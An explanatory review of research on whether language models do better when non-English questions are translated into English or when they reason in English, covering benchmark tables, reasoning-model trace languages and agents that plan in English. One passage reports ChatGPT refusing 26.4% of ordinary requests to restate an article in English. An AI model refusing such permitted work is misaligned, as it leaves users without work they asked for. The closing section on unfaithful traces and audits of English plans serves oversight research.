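The 2022 experiments of *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* compared native reasoning, an English chain of thought and translate-then-solve with Google Translate. PaLM and GPT-3 solved these percentages of the MGSM problems:

| Route | PaLM, six high-resource languages | PaLM, four low-resource languages | GPT-3, six high-resource languages | GPT-3, four low-resource languages |
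|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | 47.9 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 7.2 |
| English chain of thought | 52.3 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 13.9 |
| Translate-then-solve | 56.3 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 40.7 |

PaLM's published averages, which include English questions, are 48.1%, 51.3% and 55.0%. Over the other ten languages they are 46.7%, 50.1% and 54.2%.

PaLM was more accurate when the question was translated into English than when it reasoned in the question's own language in nine of the ten languages, with a gain of 16 points in Swahili. The exception was Thai, where PaLM solved 52.8% of the problems by reasoning in Thai and 50.8% after translation, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance. An English chain of thought helped less, and in Bengali PaLM solved only one more problem with it.

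GPT-3 gained far more in the low-resource languages, where its accuracy rose from 7% to 41%. It solved one of the 250 problems when it reasoned in Telugu and 107 when it got them in English. Some of that gain probably reflects the number of demonstrations rather than language skill, because GPT-3's prompt had room for only one demonstration in Telugu, Bengali, Thai or Russian. Translation raised its Russian score by 20 points, compared with 10 in German, which had room for all six. But a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to account for most of the gain in the low-resource languages.

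### Self-translation

Translate-then-solve lets the model work in English and also gives it the help of a translation system trained on large collections of parallel text. If GPT-3 does better on Google Translate's English version of a maths problem than on the Telugu original, the reason could be that GPT-3 is good at English maths, that Google Translate is good at Telugu, or both.

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) had the model do its own translating. They showed it four sample sentences with English translations, had it translate the question, and then gave it only the English version to solve. Apart from the four samples, this adds no outside knowledge. If the model does better this way than when it answers the original question directly, it must have understood the original well enough to translate it but been unable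 to make full use of that understanding when answering directly.

They tested four sizes of XGLM and three of Meta's LLaMA on five tasks. Self-translation beat direct prompting on average for all seven models, by 0.3 points for the smallest XGLM and by 3.5 for the largest LLaMA tested, which has 30 billion weights. Translating with NLLB, an open translation system from Meta, helped more than self-translation, but its lead shrank as the models grew.

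These gains are small, and the scores are low. On XNLI, where guessing scores about 33%, the largest LLaMA rose from 37.0% to 43.5%. The direct route was also at a disadvantage because the researchers machine-translated an English prompt when no native-language one existed, which they concede is not ideal. Better native wording might have closed some of the gap.

### Seven prompts on six benchmarks

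Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, ran a much broader comparison, covering 24 languages and using no demonstrations. Besides MGSM, XCOPA and XNLI, they used PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?), MKQA (short factual questions) and XL-Sum (summaries of news articles). Their main models were ChatGPT, in the GPT-3.5 version of November 2023, and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They tried seven prompts, and the table gives ChatGPT's scores:

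| Prompt | Maths, high-resource | Maths, low-resource | All six tasks, high-resource | All six tasks, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native question and instructions | 44.4 | 19.4 | 50.8 | 40.8 |
| Native question, English instructions | 50.3 | 27.3 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Native reasoning | 65.1 | 27.1 | 53.8 | 41.8 |
| English chain of thought | 70.5 | 47.1 | 59.6 | 49.6 |
| Restate the question in English, then reason | 70.4 | 50.1 | 56.7 | 51.1 |
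| Google Translate, then reason | 74.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| NLLB, then reason | 65.6 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 54.2 |

Translating questions into English with Google Translate gave the best average accuracy for both models. On maths questions in low-resource languages, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 27.1% to 72.7%, nearly its score in high-resource languages. With NLLB's translations instead, ChatGPT did worse in high-resource languages than when it simply reasoned in English.

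Liu and colleagues also had the models translate the maths problems into English themselves. In the four low-resource languages, ChatGPT averaged 27.1% with native-language reasoning, 61.5% with its own translations and 72.7% with Google's. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from ChatGPT's own English ability and one quarter from the outside translator. Llama 2 averaged 5.6%, 10.0% and 50.0% in the same three conditions, so almost all of its gain came from the outside translator. In high-resource languages, ChatGPT did about as well with its own translations (75.9%) as with Google's (74.7%).

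ChatGPT reached 61.5% accuracy when it first wrote out a full English translation and then worked only from that, compared with 47.1% on the same questions with an English chain of thought. Translating first seems to help more than an instruction to think in English.

#### Exceptions among the benchmarks

Summaries were the main exception. In high-resource languages, ChatGPT scored 33.3 with English instructions and the original article, and 30.6 with a translated article. The score counts words shared with a reference summary, so a summary that goes through English and back can lose points for using different words. Llama 2 nevertheless scored higher with translation. ChatGPT's summaries scored worst when the prompt had it restate the article in English, because it refused 26.4% of these requests.

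On XNLI, ChatGPT did best with English instructions and an untranslated question, reaching 64.6% accuracy in high-resource languages and 61.8% in low-resource ones. Translating the question into English lowered accuracy to 62.4% and 59.1%.

#### Requests from real users

Benchmark questions differ a lot from what people ask chatbots, so Liu and colleagues took up to 100 requests in each of ten languages from ShareGPT, a website where people share ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered both the original request and Google's English translation of it, and Google translated the English answer back into the original language. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

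With Llama 2, the English route won more often in all ten languages. With ChatGPT, answers to the original request won more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and results for low-resource languages varied. The samples are small, and the English-route answers went through a second machine translation, which probably lowered their marks for style somewhat. Users of the English route would face the same problem, so the comparison is still fair for practical purposes.

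Some requests lose part of their meaning in translation. One user asked ChatGPT in Chinese to polish a dialogue into a scene of at least 200 characters, a limit with no exact English equivalent. GPT-4o classified 30% to 74% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. Its standard was loose, since it included the dialogue request.

#### Exam questions and Chinese-centred models

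M3Exam consists of real multiple-choice exam questions in several languages, none of them translated from English. Liu and colleagues used the questions on language and social science, such as one about the meaning of a Swahili proverb. Translating the questions into English raised Llama 2's accuracy in every language, probably because the model understood the other languages so poorly that even a flawed English version was an improvement. Results for ChatGPT were mixed.

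Two more models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B and 01.AI's Yi-34B, were trained heavily on Chinese as well as English. Both did worse on the Chinese exam questions after translation into English, but translation often helped with questions in other languages, particularly for Yi.

Liu and colleagues report that translating Chinese maths problems into English raised accuracy by 37.2 points for ChatGPT, 16 for Llama 2, 8 for Yi and 2.8 for Qwen. Most of these gains overstate the effect of language, because only the translated questions came with an instruction to think step by step. Compared with step-by-step reasoning in Chinese, translation raised accuracy by 8.8 points for ChatGPT, 19.2 for Llama 2 and 6.0 for Yi, and lowered it by 1.6 for Qwen.

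### When the bridge pays

A simple formula accounts for most of this. Let $t$ be the share of questions whose meaning survives translation, $E$ the model's accuracy on English questions, $G$ its accuracy when the translation is bad, and $N$ its accuracy on the native route. Translate-then-solve wins if

$$tE + (1-t)G > N$$

or, rearranged (as long as $E$ is greater than $G$), if

$$t > \frac{N-G}{E-G}$$

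GPT-3 solved 53.6% of the problems in English and 42.8% after they were translated from Telugu into English. If it never solves a badly translated problem, so that $G = 0$, then $t = 42.8/53.6$, or about 0.80. Its native score in Telugu was 0.4%, so translation would have raised accuracy with any $t$ above 0.01.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- **Bad translations are hopeless.** A model can often solve a problem in which only a name or an object is wrong. If GPT-3 solved a fifth of the badly translated problems, $t$ would be 0.68 instead of 0.80.
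- **Translation spoils easy and hard questions equally.** If it mostly spoils long, hard questions that the model would have failed anyway, more translations are bad than the formula suggests, but they cost less.
- **Correct but clumsy English does no harm.** If it does, the formula counts the damage as lost meaning.
- **The English and Telugu questions are equally hard.** This is roughly true on a parallel benchmark, and there is no way to check it for questions that exist in only one language.

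If the formula is right, $t$ should depend on the translations and not on the model, so it should be similar for PaLM and GPT-3, which both used Google Translate. It is about 0.80 for both models in Telugu and 0.96 for both in Spanish. The two values differ most in Swahili, where $t$ is 0.70 for GPT-3 and 0.82 for PaLM, but this could be chance with only 250 problems.

A more recent case comes from Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, on fairly easy maths problems, with GPT-4.1 as the translator. Here are five cases, again with $G = 0$:

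| Model and language | Native ($N$) | English ($E$) | Translated | Implied $t$ | $t$ needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Telugu | 0.4 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| PaLM, Telugu | 45.6 | 62.4 | 49.6 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| PaLM, Thai | 52.8 | 62.4 | 50.8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, Yoruba | 8.5 | 95.7 | 78.4 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | 89.6 | 95.7 | 90.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

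Translating into English raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 70 points in Yoruba and about one point in Korean, even though translation from Yoruba is worse. The model is so weak in Yoruba that a translator could spoil most of the questions and still help. In Korean, a translator that spoiled 7 questions in 100 would cancel the gain.

The formula also works for an English chain of thought, if $t$ is the share of questions that the model understands well enough to restate in English. For GPT-3 in Telugu, which scored 5.6% with an English chain of thought, $t$ is about 0.10. So a model that can barely read a language gains little from an English chain of thought but a lot from an outside translator. Models trained to reason face the same tradeoff. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that they generally do better in English but sometimes mistranslate a question that they would probably have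 understood in the original language.

### Better models gain less

As models improve in other languages, $N$ approaches $E$ and there is less to gain from using English. *No One Fits All* tested DeepSeek-v3.1, a Chinese model, on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. When the model translated the questions into English itself, its score changed by −0.4 points in Chinese, 0.4 in Spanish, 0.9 in German and 1.3 in Hindi. It rose by 7.5 points in Swahili, 8.0 in Sinhala and 22.6 in Yoruba.

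DeepSeek scored 36.1% in Korean and 84.8% after translation into English. The researchers suggest that Korean is badly underrepresented in the training data, but a fault in the prompt or the marking seems more likely, because Korean has a lot of text online and the model scored higher in Yoruba (39.0%). Without Korean, the average gain from translation drops from 9.2 points to 4.9.

The same study found that translation helped most where the translations were worst, with a gain of 14.2 points in the tenth of questions with the lowest translation quality. Those questions came mostly from low-resource languages, in which the model's native answers were even worse. Within a single language, a better translation should still help. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on MGSM generally rose with translation quality.

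Languages other than English can also serve as the bridge. Takase and Honda had Qwen3-32B reason in three languages about questions in the eleven MGSM languages. Its average accuracy was 87.7% when reasoning in English, 86.4% in Chinese and 84.5% in Japanese. On Chinese questions it did slightly better reasoning in Chinese (89.6%) than in English (87.6%), but on Japanese questions it did much worse in Japanese (77.6%) than in English (87.2%). This suggests that any language in which the model is strong makes a good bridge, and for most models that language is English.

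#### Direct prompting with PaLM 2

*Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to translating questions into English first. It tested PaLM 2, PaLM's more multilingual successor, on six benchmarks in 108 languages. The larger version of the model did better without translation in 94 of those languages. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, it averaged 88.4% without translation and 84.3% after Google Translate. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, it scored 85.9 without translation and 78.7 with it.

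Intrator and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair to translation. An answer that has gone through English may no longer match the exact words of the passage, so they dropped questions whose correct answer changed when they translated it into English and back. They also translated all the answers into English and scored them again in English, and direct prompting with the larger model still scored higher on average.

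Translating into English consistently beat direct prompting in seven languages, all of them low-resource: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. But direct prompting still did better in over 85% of the 60 languages that the researchers counted as low-resource. This result favours direct prompting much more than the DeepSeek one does, and the tasks may be part of the reason. None of the six benchmarks tests maths, and most of the items include a passage or an article, so there is more text in which translation errors can occur. The count of 94 also depends heavily on Belebele, which supplies 104 of the languages.

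Whether translation appears to help also depends on whether one counts languages or averages scores. Intrator and colleagues reanalyzed published GPT-4 results in which translation had the better average, and found that direct prompting scored higher in most languages. A few languages with huge gains from translation had pulled up the average. An average that includes Yoruba is therefore a poor guide for someone who works in German.

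Training on more languages seems to reduce a model's need for English translation. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested models on matching new claims with earlier fact-checks. Translating the text into English helped most of them, but Command R+, which was trained on more languages, did better with the original text.

### Translating only part of the prompt

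A prompt can also be translated in part. Mondshine and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts per language, on four tasks in 35 languages, and report that translating selected parts beat both translating everything and translating nothing. The result is weaker than it sounds because they picked the best combination for each language after seeing all the scores, on a sample of 250 questions. The best of two dozen noisy scores will usually beat any two chosen in advance.

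The results for the separate parts of the prompt are more useful. When GPT-3.5 had to find an answer in a passage, leaving the passage in its original language was associated with better scores in all eleven languages. This makes sense because the answer has to be a phrase from the passage. For summaries, English instructions were associated with better scores in nine of ten languages, most clearly in low-resource ones such as Uzbek and Persian.

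English instructions may help less now than they once did. They raised ChatGPT's average by more than 5 points in tests by Liu and colleagues. But *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), which tested three models on three benchmarks, found that English system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) did slightly worse than system prompts in the user's language. The difference was small enough that a developer who serves many languages can reasonably keep a single English prompt.

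### Do translated benchmarks favour the bridge?

Most of the evidence for translation comes from parallel benchmarks, which probably make the English route look better than it is. Etxaniz and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. Questions that were first written in English are easy to translate back, so $t$ in the formula is too high. A Telugu speaker writing for other Telugu speakers may use idioms, kinship terms or names of local institutions that have no short English equivalent. If the model also saw the English originals in training, $E$ is too high as well.

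Tests written in the original language avoid both problems. On M3Exam, translation into English helped Llama 2 in every language but hurt Qwen and Yi in Chinese. On XL-Sum, whose articles were also not translated from English, ChatGPT, Qwen and Yi did better with native prompts. So the objection is partly right, but the gains of a model that is weak in other languages do not depend on the test questions having been translated from English.

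Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025), in *MultiNRC*, made a closer comparison. Native speakers wrote 1,055 difficult questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, and human translators produced English versions of the 580 on maths and on culture and tradition. One of the maths questions is about *viager*, a French arrangement in which the buyer of a house pays the occupant a monthly sum for life. Fourteen models answered both versions. These are the average changes in accuracy, in points, when the question was in English:

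| Original language | Maths | Culture and tradition |
|---|---|---|
| French | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Spanish | +19.1 | +3.5 |
| Chinese | +12.5 | +1.4 |

The gains in Spanish and Chinese maths are large, even though both are high-resource languages and the questions had no English version. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the models recalled relevant background, such as old units of measurement, more reliably in English.

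Two features of the test probably favour English. First, the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong in the original language. Some of those wrong answers must have been bad luck, so scores would rise on the English versions even if translation didn't help. This can't explain all of the gain, because the same filter applied to French, where maths accuracy rose by only one point. Second, the English versions came from people who understood the point of each question, and a machine translator would lose more of the meaning.

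A test written in the original language does not necessarily measure skill in that language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most of the mistakes models make on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge with native questions, come from gaps in factual knowledge. Translating into English does not help a model that does not know the fact in any language. It can also lower accuracy. In *CulturALL* (2026), models scored 8 points lower on English versions of culturally specific questions than on the originals.

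The other 475 questions in MultiNRC have no English version because they depend on grammar or wordplay. One French riddle asks for a word that is masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural. The answer is *délice* ("delight"). The riddle has no English equivalent because English nouns have no grammatical gender.

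## Why do reasoning models work in English, and can they be told not to?

Reasoning models work in English mainly because developers train them on English reasoning. Telling such a model to think in another language often has little effect. Starting its reasoning with a few words in that language usually makes it switch, but its accuracy falls. The drop is small for easy maths in languages such as German and French, and large for hard problems and for languages such as Swahili.

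### From the prompt to a trained habit

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model often checks its work, drops an approach and starts again as it writes. Some developers train the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding traces that end in a correct answer. Others train it to imitate traces from a stronger model.

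PaLM reasoned in English about German questions because its demonstrations contained English reasoning. A reasoning model doesn't need such demonstrations to reason in English. A user can write in Hindi and get an answer in Hindi after a long English trace.

It takes surprisingly little training to make a model reason in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) studied s1, a version of Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5 trained further on 1,000 English maths and science problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Before that training, Qwen2.5 answered MGSM problems in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. Afterwards it reasoned and answered mostly in English.

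The English training also improved the model's maths in other languages. For the version with 14 billion weights, average accuracy on MGSM rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and accuracy in Swahili rose from 40.4% to 57.2%. But more English training can lower accuracy in other languages. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 English and Chinese samples, and it scored 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu, compared with 40.4% and 50.8% for Qwen2.5. Yong and colleagues suggest that so much training in two languages made the model forget languages it knew less well.

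Developers use English traces partly because few exist in other languages. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), most open reasoning datasets are entirely in English, and the few with long traces in other languages are mostly maths. Rewards also affect which language a model reasons in. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models rewarded for reasoning in English did so in 90.7% of their traces, and models rewarded for reasoning in the training language did so in 94.9%. Rewarding only correct answers probably also favours English, because English traces are more often right.

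*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* found that most models reasoned mainly in English on translated problems from a hard American maths contest. Partial exceptions included some Qwen3 models in Chinese and Russian.

English traces also keep some of the original language. Yong and colleagues examined s1's traces for questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, and at least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English. In most of the others, the model quoted a phrase from the question and worked out its meaning in English. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the model has to find the total. It quotes the Japanese for "half of that", decides that "that" means the blue fibre, and gets 3. It also considers a different Japanese wording that would have changed the answer, so it is doing more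 than translating.

### Instructions and prefilled words

The obvious way to change the language a model reasons in is to ask for another one in the user's message or the system prompt. A stronger method is to prefill the trace, which means writing the first words of the model's reasoning for it. If the trace starts with "Okay, let me try to figure this out" in Thai, the model will most likely continue in Thai. Prefilling requires control over the model's raw input, which people have when they run an open model themselves but not usually when they use a chat app.

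Yong and colleagues tested both methods on MGSM, along with a third in which they added "Wait" in the question's language after the English reasoning ended, to make the model continue. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter version of s1. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

| Method | In the question's language, high-resource (%) | In the question's language, low-resource (%) | Accuracy, high-resource (%) | Accuracy, low-resource (%) |
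|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 80.8 |
| Translated "Wait" | 30.4 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| System prompt | 71.4 | 6.2 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| Prefilled words and "Wait" | 99.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| All three | 99.7 | 96.6 | 90.5 | 73.4 |

In the high-resource languages, the model can write its reasoning in the user's language and lose less than a point. In the low-resource languages, the system prompt barely changed the language of the reasoning, and the methods that did change it lowered scores by 5 to 7 points. The smaller 7-billion-parameter version lost 9 points in these languages under the strictest method.

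Reasoning in a low-resource language also takes more computation, because the same text requires more tokens. Traces in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu often exceeded 3,000 tokens. On the same problems, reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French.

#### Harder questions

School maths is easy for these models, which may hide some of the cost. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, added problems from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They put each question into eleven languages and asked models to think in each of the eleven. Then they repeated this with a prefilled sentence announcing the language. These are the results for the two largest models, each with 32 billion weights:

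| Model and test | In the requested language, asked (%) | In the requested language, prefilled (%) | Accuracy, asked (%) | Accuracy, prefilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Distilled R1, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Distilled R1, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
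| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

On the contest problems, both models lost about a third of their correct answers. However, the averages appear to cover every combination of question language and requested language, including some of little practical use, such as reasoning in Telugu about a German question. They show that controlling the language of the trace lowers accuracy on hard problems, but they do not separately measure reasoning in the question's own language.

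Qi and colleagues also report which language distilled R1 used on AIME when it was asked to reason in the language of the question. It complied in 98% of traces for Bengali, 97% for Telugu, 42% for Thai, 25% for Swahili and 3% for French, where it used English instead. For Japanese it complied in 9% of traces and wrote 80% in Chinese. An automatic detector identified the languages, and it can misjudge traces that are mostly formulas. Even so, compliance does not follow the amount of training text, since French has far more than Bengali.

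Further training can make a model reason in the requested language, but it can also reduce accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the version with 7 billion weights on 100 translated examples per language, which raised compliance to nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu and about 80% in Japanese. Accuracy fell on all the tests, and training on 250 examples recovered little of the loss.

There is less evidence outside maths and science, but it points the same way. *MET* (2026) found that prompting a small Qwen3 model to reason in the user's language lowered its score on moral questions by 2.17 points on average. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a case that should favour native reasoning, in which a model had to answer German questions from German documents. Forcing the model to reason in German still did no better than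 the English reasoning it used by default.

### Misreading and bad reasoning

A model that fails a Swahili problem may have misunderstood the question or reasoned badly in Swahili. Yong and colleagues provide the numbers to separate the two, because they ran s1 with 14 billion weights on every pairing of question language and reasoning language. For English and Swahili, the percentages correct were:

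| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Accuracy fell by 35 to 40 points when the question was in Swahili, and by 10 to 15 when the reasoning was in Swahili. Telugu shows much the same pattern, with 60.0% accuracy for Telugu questions with English reasoning and 84.0% for English questions with Telugu reasoning. The limits of MGSM as a translated benchmark may explain some of the gap. But on these figures, misreading the question is a bigger problem than reasoning in the language, and reasoning in English does not fix it.

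The language of the reasoning seems to matter more for larger models and harder questions. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on MGSM and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, which the researchers translated into Danish, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu. They ran six open models four times each, setting the reasoning language with both a system prompt and prefilled words. On MGSM, English reasoning had a larger lead when the question's language was less well resourced. The lead was much larger on GPQA-Diamond, where Danish reasoning lost the least accuracy. When the models reasoned in English, their GPQA scores were fairly similar across languages, so they could apparently read the questions well enough but had trouble with expert reasoning in languages such as Malayalam.

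The researchers suggest a partial explanation based on the traces. They had GPT-4o mini count four habits of good problem-solving in the traces of one model, QwQ-32B: setting subgoals, checking results, abandoning failed approaches and working backwards from the goal. All four were more frequent in English traces. These are counts per trace, so a longer trace would score higher even if the model reasoned no better. A correlation between these habits and accuracy also does not show that the habits cause the accuracy.

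#### "Lost in translation"

Reasoning in English can also introduce translation errors. In one problem from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Mike has three remaining pen pals, and the Hindi text means that he writes each of them two five-page letters a week. At six minutes a page, that takes three hours. QwQ-32B translated the line as "he sends 2 letters" when reasoning in English and answered two hours, but it answered three when reasoning in Hindi.

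To measure how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-4o mini judge whether QwQ-32B's trace had omitted or mistranslated part of the question in cases where the model reasoned in English and answered wrongly. On MGSM, GPT-4o mini flagged such errors in 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures ranged from 44% to 33%.

These are shares of errors, not of all questions. If a model answered 80% of the questions correctly, a share of 0.77 would mean that translation had caused wrong answers on about 15% of all questions. The judge's verdicts matched those of native speakers on 77% of 150 examples in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. Its false alarms and misses roughly balanced, so the overall share for those languages may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

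A harder problem is that the judge saw only the English trace. The researchers define these errors as ones that would not arise if the model reasoned in the question's own language, but the judge had no way to check this. A model that mistranslates a Swahili sentence may have misunderstood it, and would then misunderstand it when reasoning in Swahili too. This is likely in many cases, because s1 did even worse on Swahili questions when it reasoned in Swahili. The pen-pal problem shows that reasoning in the question's language sometimes avoids the error, but not that it would avoid three quarters of the errors.

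### A model that thinks in Japanese

Prompting a model to reason in a language it was never trained to reason in is perhaps an unfair test. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) instead trained a model with 8 billion weights to reason in Japanese, starting from Qwen-3-Swallow, a version of Qwen3 given extra training on a large amount of Japanese text. Jinnai first trained it briefly on maths and coding traces translated into Japanese, then used a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, Japanese reasoning and a correct answer.

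The extra Japanese text was essential. Without it, ordinary Qwen3 used Japanese in only 6 of 192 traces after 4,000 training steps, and in the same number after 15,000. The Swallow-based model was reasoning entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps, and later did so even when the question was in English. A reward can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes, and ordinary Qwen3 almost never reasoned in Japanese unless the task asked for it.

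The trained model was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests of maths, science and coding, but did worse than them on the Japanese versions of the science and maths tests. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training tasks were in English, even though the reasoning was in Japanese.

Jinnai also gave the models three cultural tests, on which Japanese reasoning might be expected to help. Two ask whether everyday behaviour is morally acceptable. One of these was written in Japan, and the other is a Japanese translation of a test from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The third, Jubaku, measures cultural bias. The percentages were:

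| Test | Japanese reasoning | Swallow | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality | 86.7 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| Translated English-speaking morality | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Jubaku | 85.8 | 97.9 | 92.9 |

The Japanese-reasoning model did worse than Swallow on all three. Jinnai concludes that reasoning in Japanese does not by itself bring cultural knowledge. The comparison does not isolate the language of the reasoning, though, because the Japanese-reasoning model also had a lot of extra training on maths and code, which may have weakened its social judgment in any language. The fall on the translated test supports this explanation. Swallow's lead of nearly 18 points over Qwen3 on Japanese morality suggests that the Japanese training text mattered much more than the language of the reasoning.

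Yong and colleagues reached a similar result without any new training. They gave s1 general-knowledge questions, including culture-specific ones, and forced it to reason in the language of each question. The gains were small and inconsistent.

### Agents that plan in English

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave agents the same tasks in different languages and compared the steps they took. The study covered eight models, six parallel benchmarks and 41 languages in 2.38 million runs. The agents had to write a line of reasoning before each call to one of five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish.

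Those lines were mostly in English. On tasks in non-Latin scripts such as Devanagari (used for Hindi) and Tamil, about 99% of the characters in the reasoning were ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The models also used Translate, which turns text into English, more than any other tool on every benchmark except one built around arithmetic. Not all of these models were trained as reasoning models, so the preference for English extends beyond models like DeepSeek-R1.

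ASCII text is an imperfect proxy for English, because Swahili and Hindi in Latin letters can also be written in ASCII. The proxy is reasonable for tasks in Devanagari or Tamil script, since a model reasoning in the task's language would normally use its script.

The researchers then added a rule that every line of reasoning must be in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Google's Gemma 3 27B used such a script in 0.79% of its runs, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, did so in 0.08%. Because the rule had almost no effect, the experiment could not test whether agents do better or worse when they reason in the user's language.

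Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot switch off the use of English. This goes further than their evidence, and a safer conclusion is that a single instruction inside an English prompt is not enough. They tested one rule on two models. The rest of the prompt and the tool names were in English, and the only translation tool translated into English. They also did not try prefilled words, which changed the language of over 90% of the reasoning for s1 and distilled R1.

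#### Do agents depend on the translation step?

To test whether the English step matters, the researchers removed the Translate tool and looked at how similar an agent's actions were across languages. They compared two action sequences $A$ and $B$ with

$$S(A,B) = \frac{2M}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching actions in matching order and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the sequences. If the Hindi run goes Translate, Search, Finish and the English run goes Search, Finish, then $M$ is 2 and the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

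An agent does not always repeat its own steps even in one language, so the researchers ran every task twice and divided the agreement across languages by the agreement within a language. When four large models always chose their most probable token, this ratio was 71–73%. But because there are only five tools, even sequences from two unrelated tasks score about 0.56 for agreement. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to 15–18%, which is a better measure of how much of an agent's plan stays the same when the language changes.

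Removing Translate raised agents' raw agreement across languages in all four models tested, because the action sequences became shorter and short sequences score higher. When the researchers compared sequences of similar length, agreement fell on four of the six benchmarks in three of the models, and on only one in Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M also used Translate least, opening 43% of its non-English runs with it, compared with 70% to 84% for the others.

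Agents that rely on English therefore seem to need it to act consistently, but the evidence is modest. For any one model, a result that holds on four of six benchmarks could easily be luck, and each condition was run only once. Matching the lengths also requires choosing which set of runs to adjust, and that choice changed the sign of the overall result for two of the three models. Only Gemma's result fell clearly under both choices.

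A second experiment, which required agents to translate first, produced somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers predicted in advance that this would most help models that rarely translated first on their own. Agreement rose on five of six benchmarks for the two models with the most room to change, and on three and two benchmarks for the other two.

The study is also limited because the researchers recorded the tool calls but never executed them, so no translation or search result came back to the agent. It measures what agents plan to do, and real results might make their actions more or less similar. Agreement was only moderately related to accuracy, which varied widely by language. On XCOPA, Qwen3-235B scored 99% in its best language and 33% in its worst.

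### What users lose when they cannot read the trace

A trace lets users check an answer if they can read it. In the pen-pal problem, anyone who reads English can find the mistake in the line about two letters, but a Hindi speaker who doesn't can use only the final answer, "2 hours". Misreadings are most common in low-resource languages, so the users who most need to check the trace are also the least able to read it.

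The stakes are higher with agents because they take actions. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that companies write permissions, rate limits and audit rules around the steps they expect an agent to take. If they test only in English, they never see errors from the translation step, which English tasks don't need. A reviewer in India may have to audit an English plan for a task that a user gave in Hindi.

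A readable trace is still not a full explanation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on their traces by cutting them short or inserting errors. If an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not get the answer from that reasoning. Models relied on their traces to varying degrees across languages. The researchers also swapped traces between languages and found that the quality and usefulness of a trace depended a lot on the language of the prompt. A trace in the user's language may therefore be easier to read but reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

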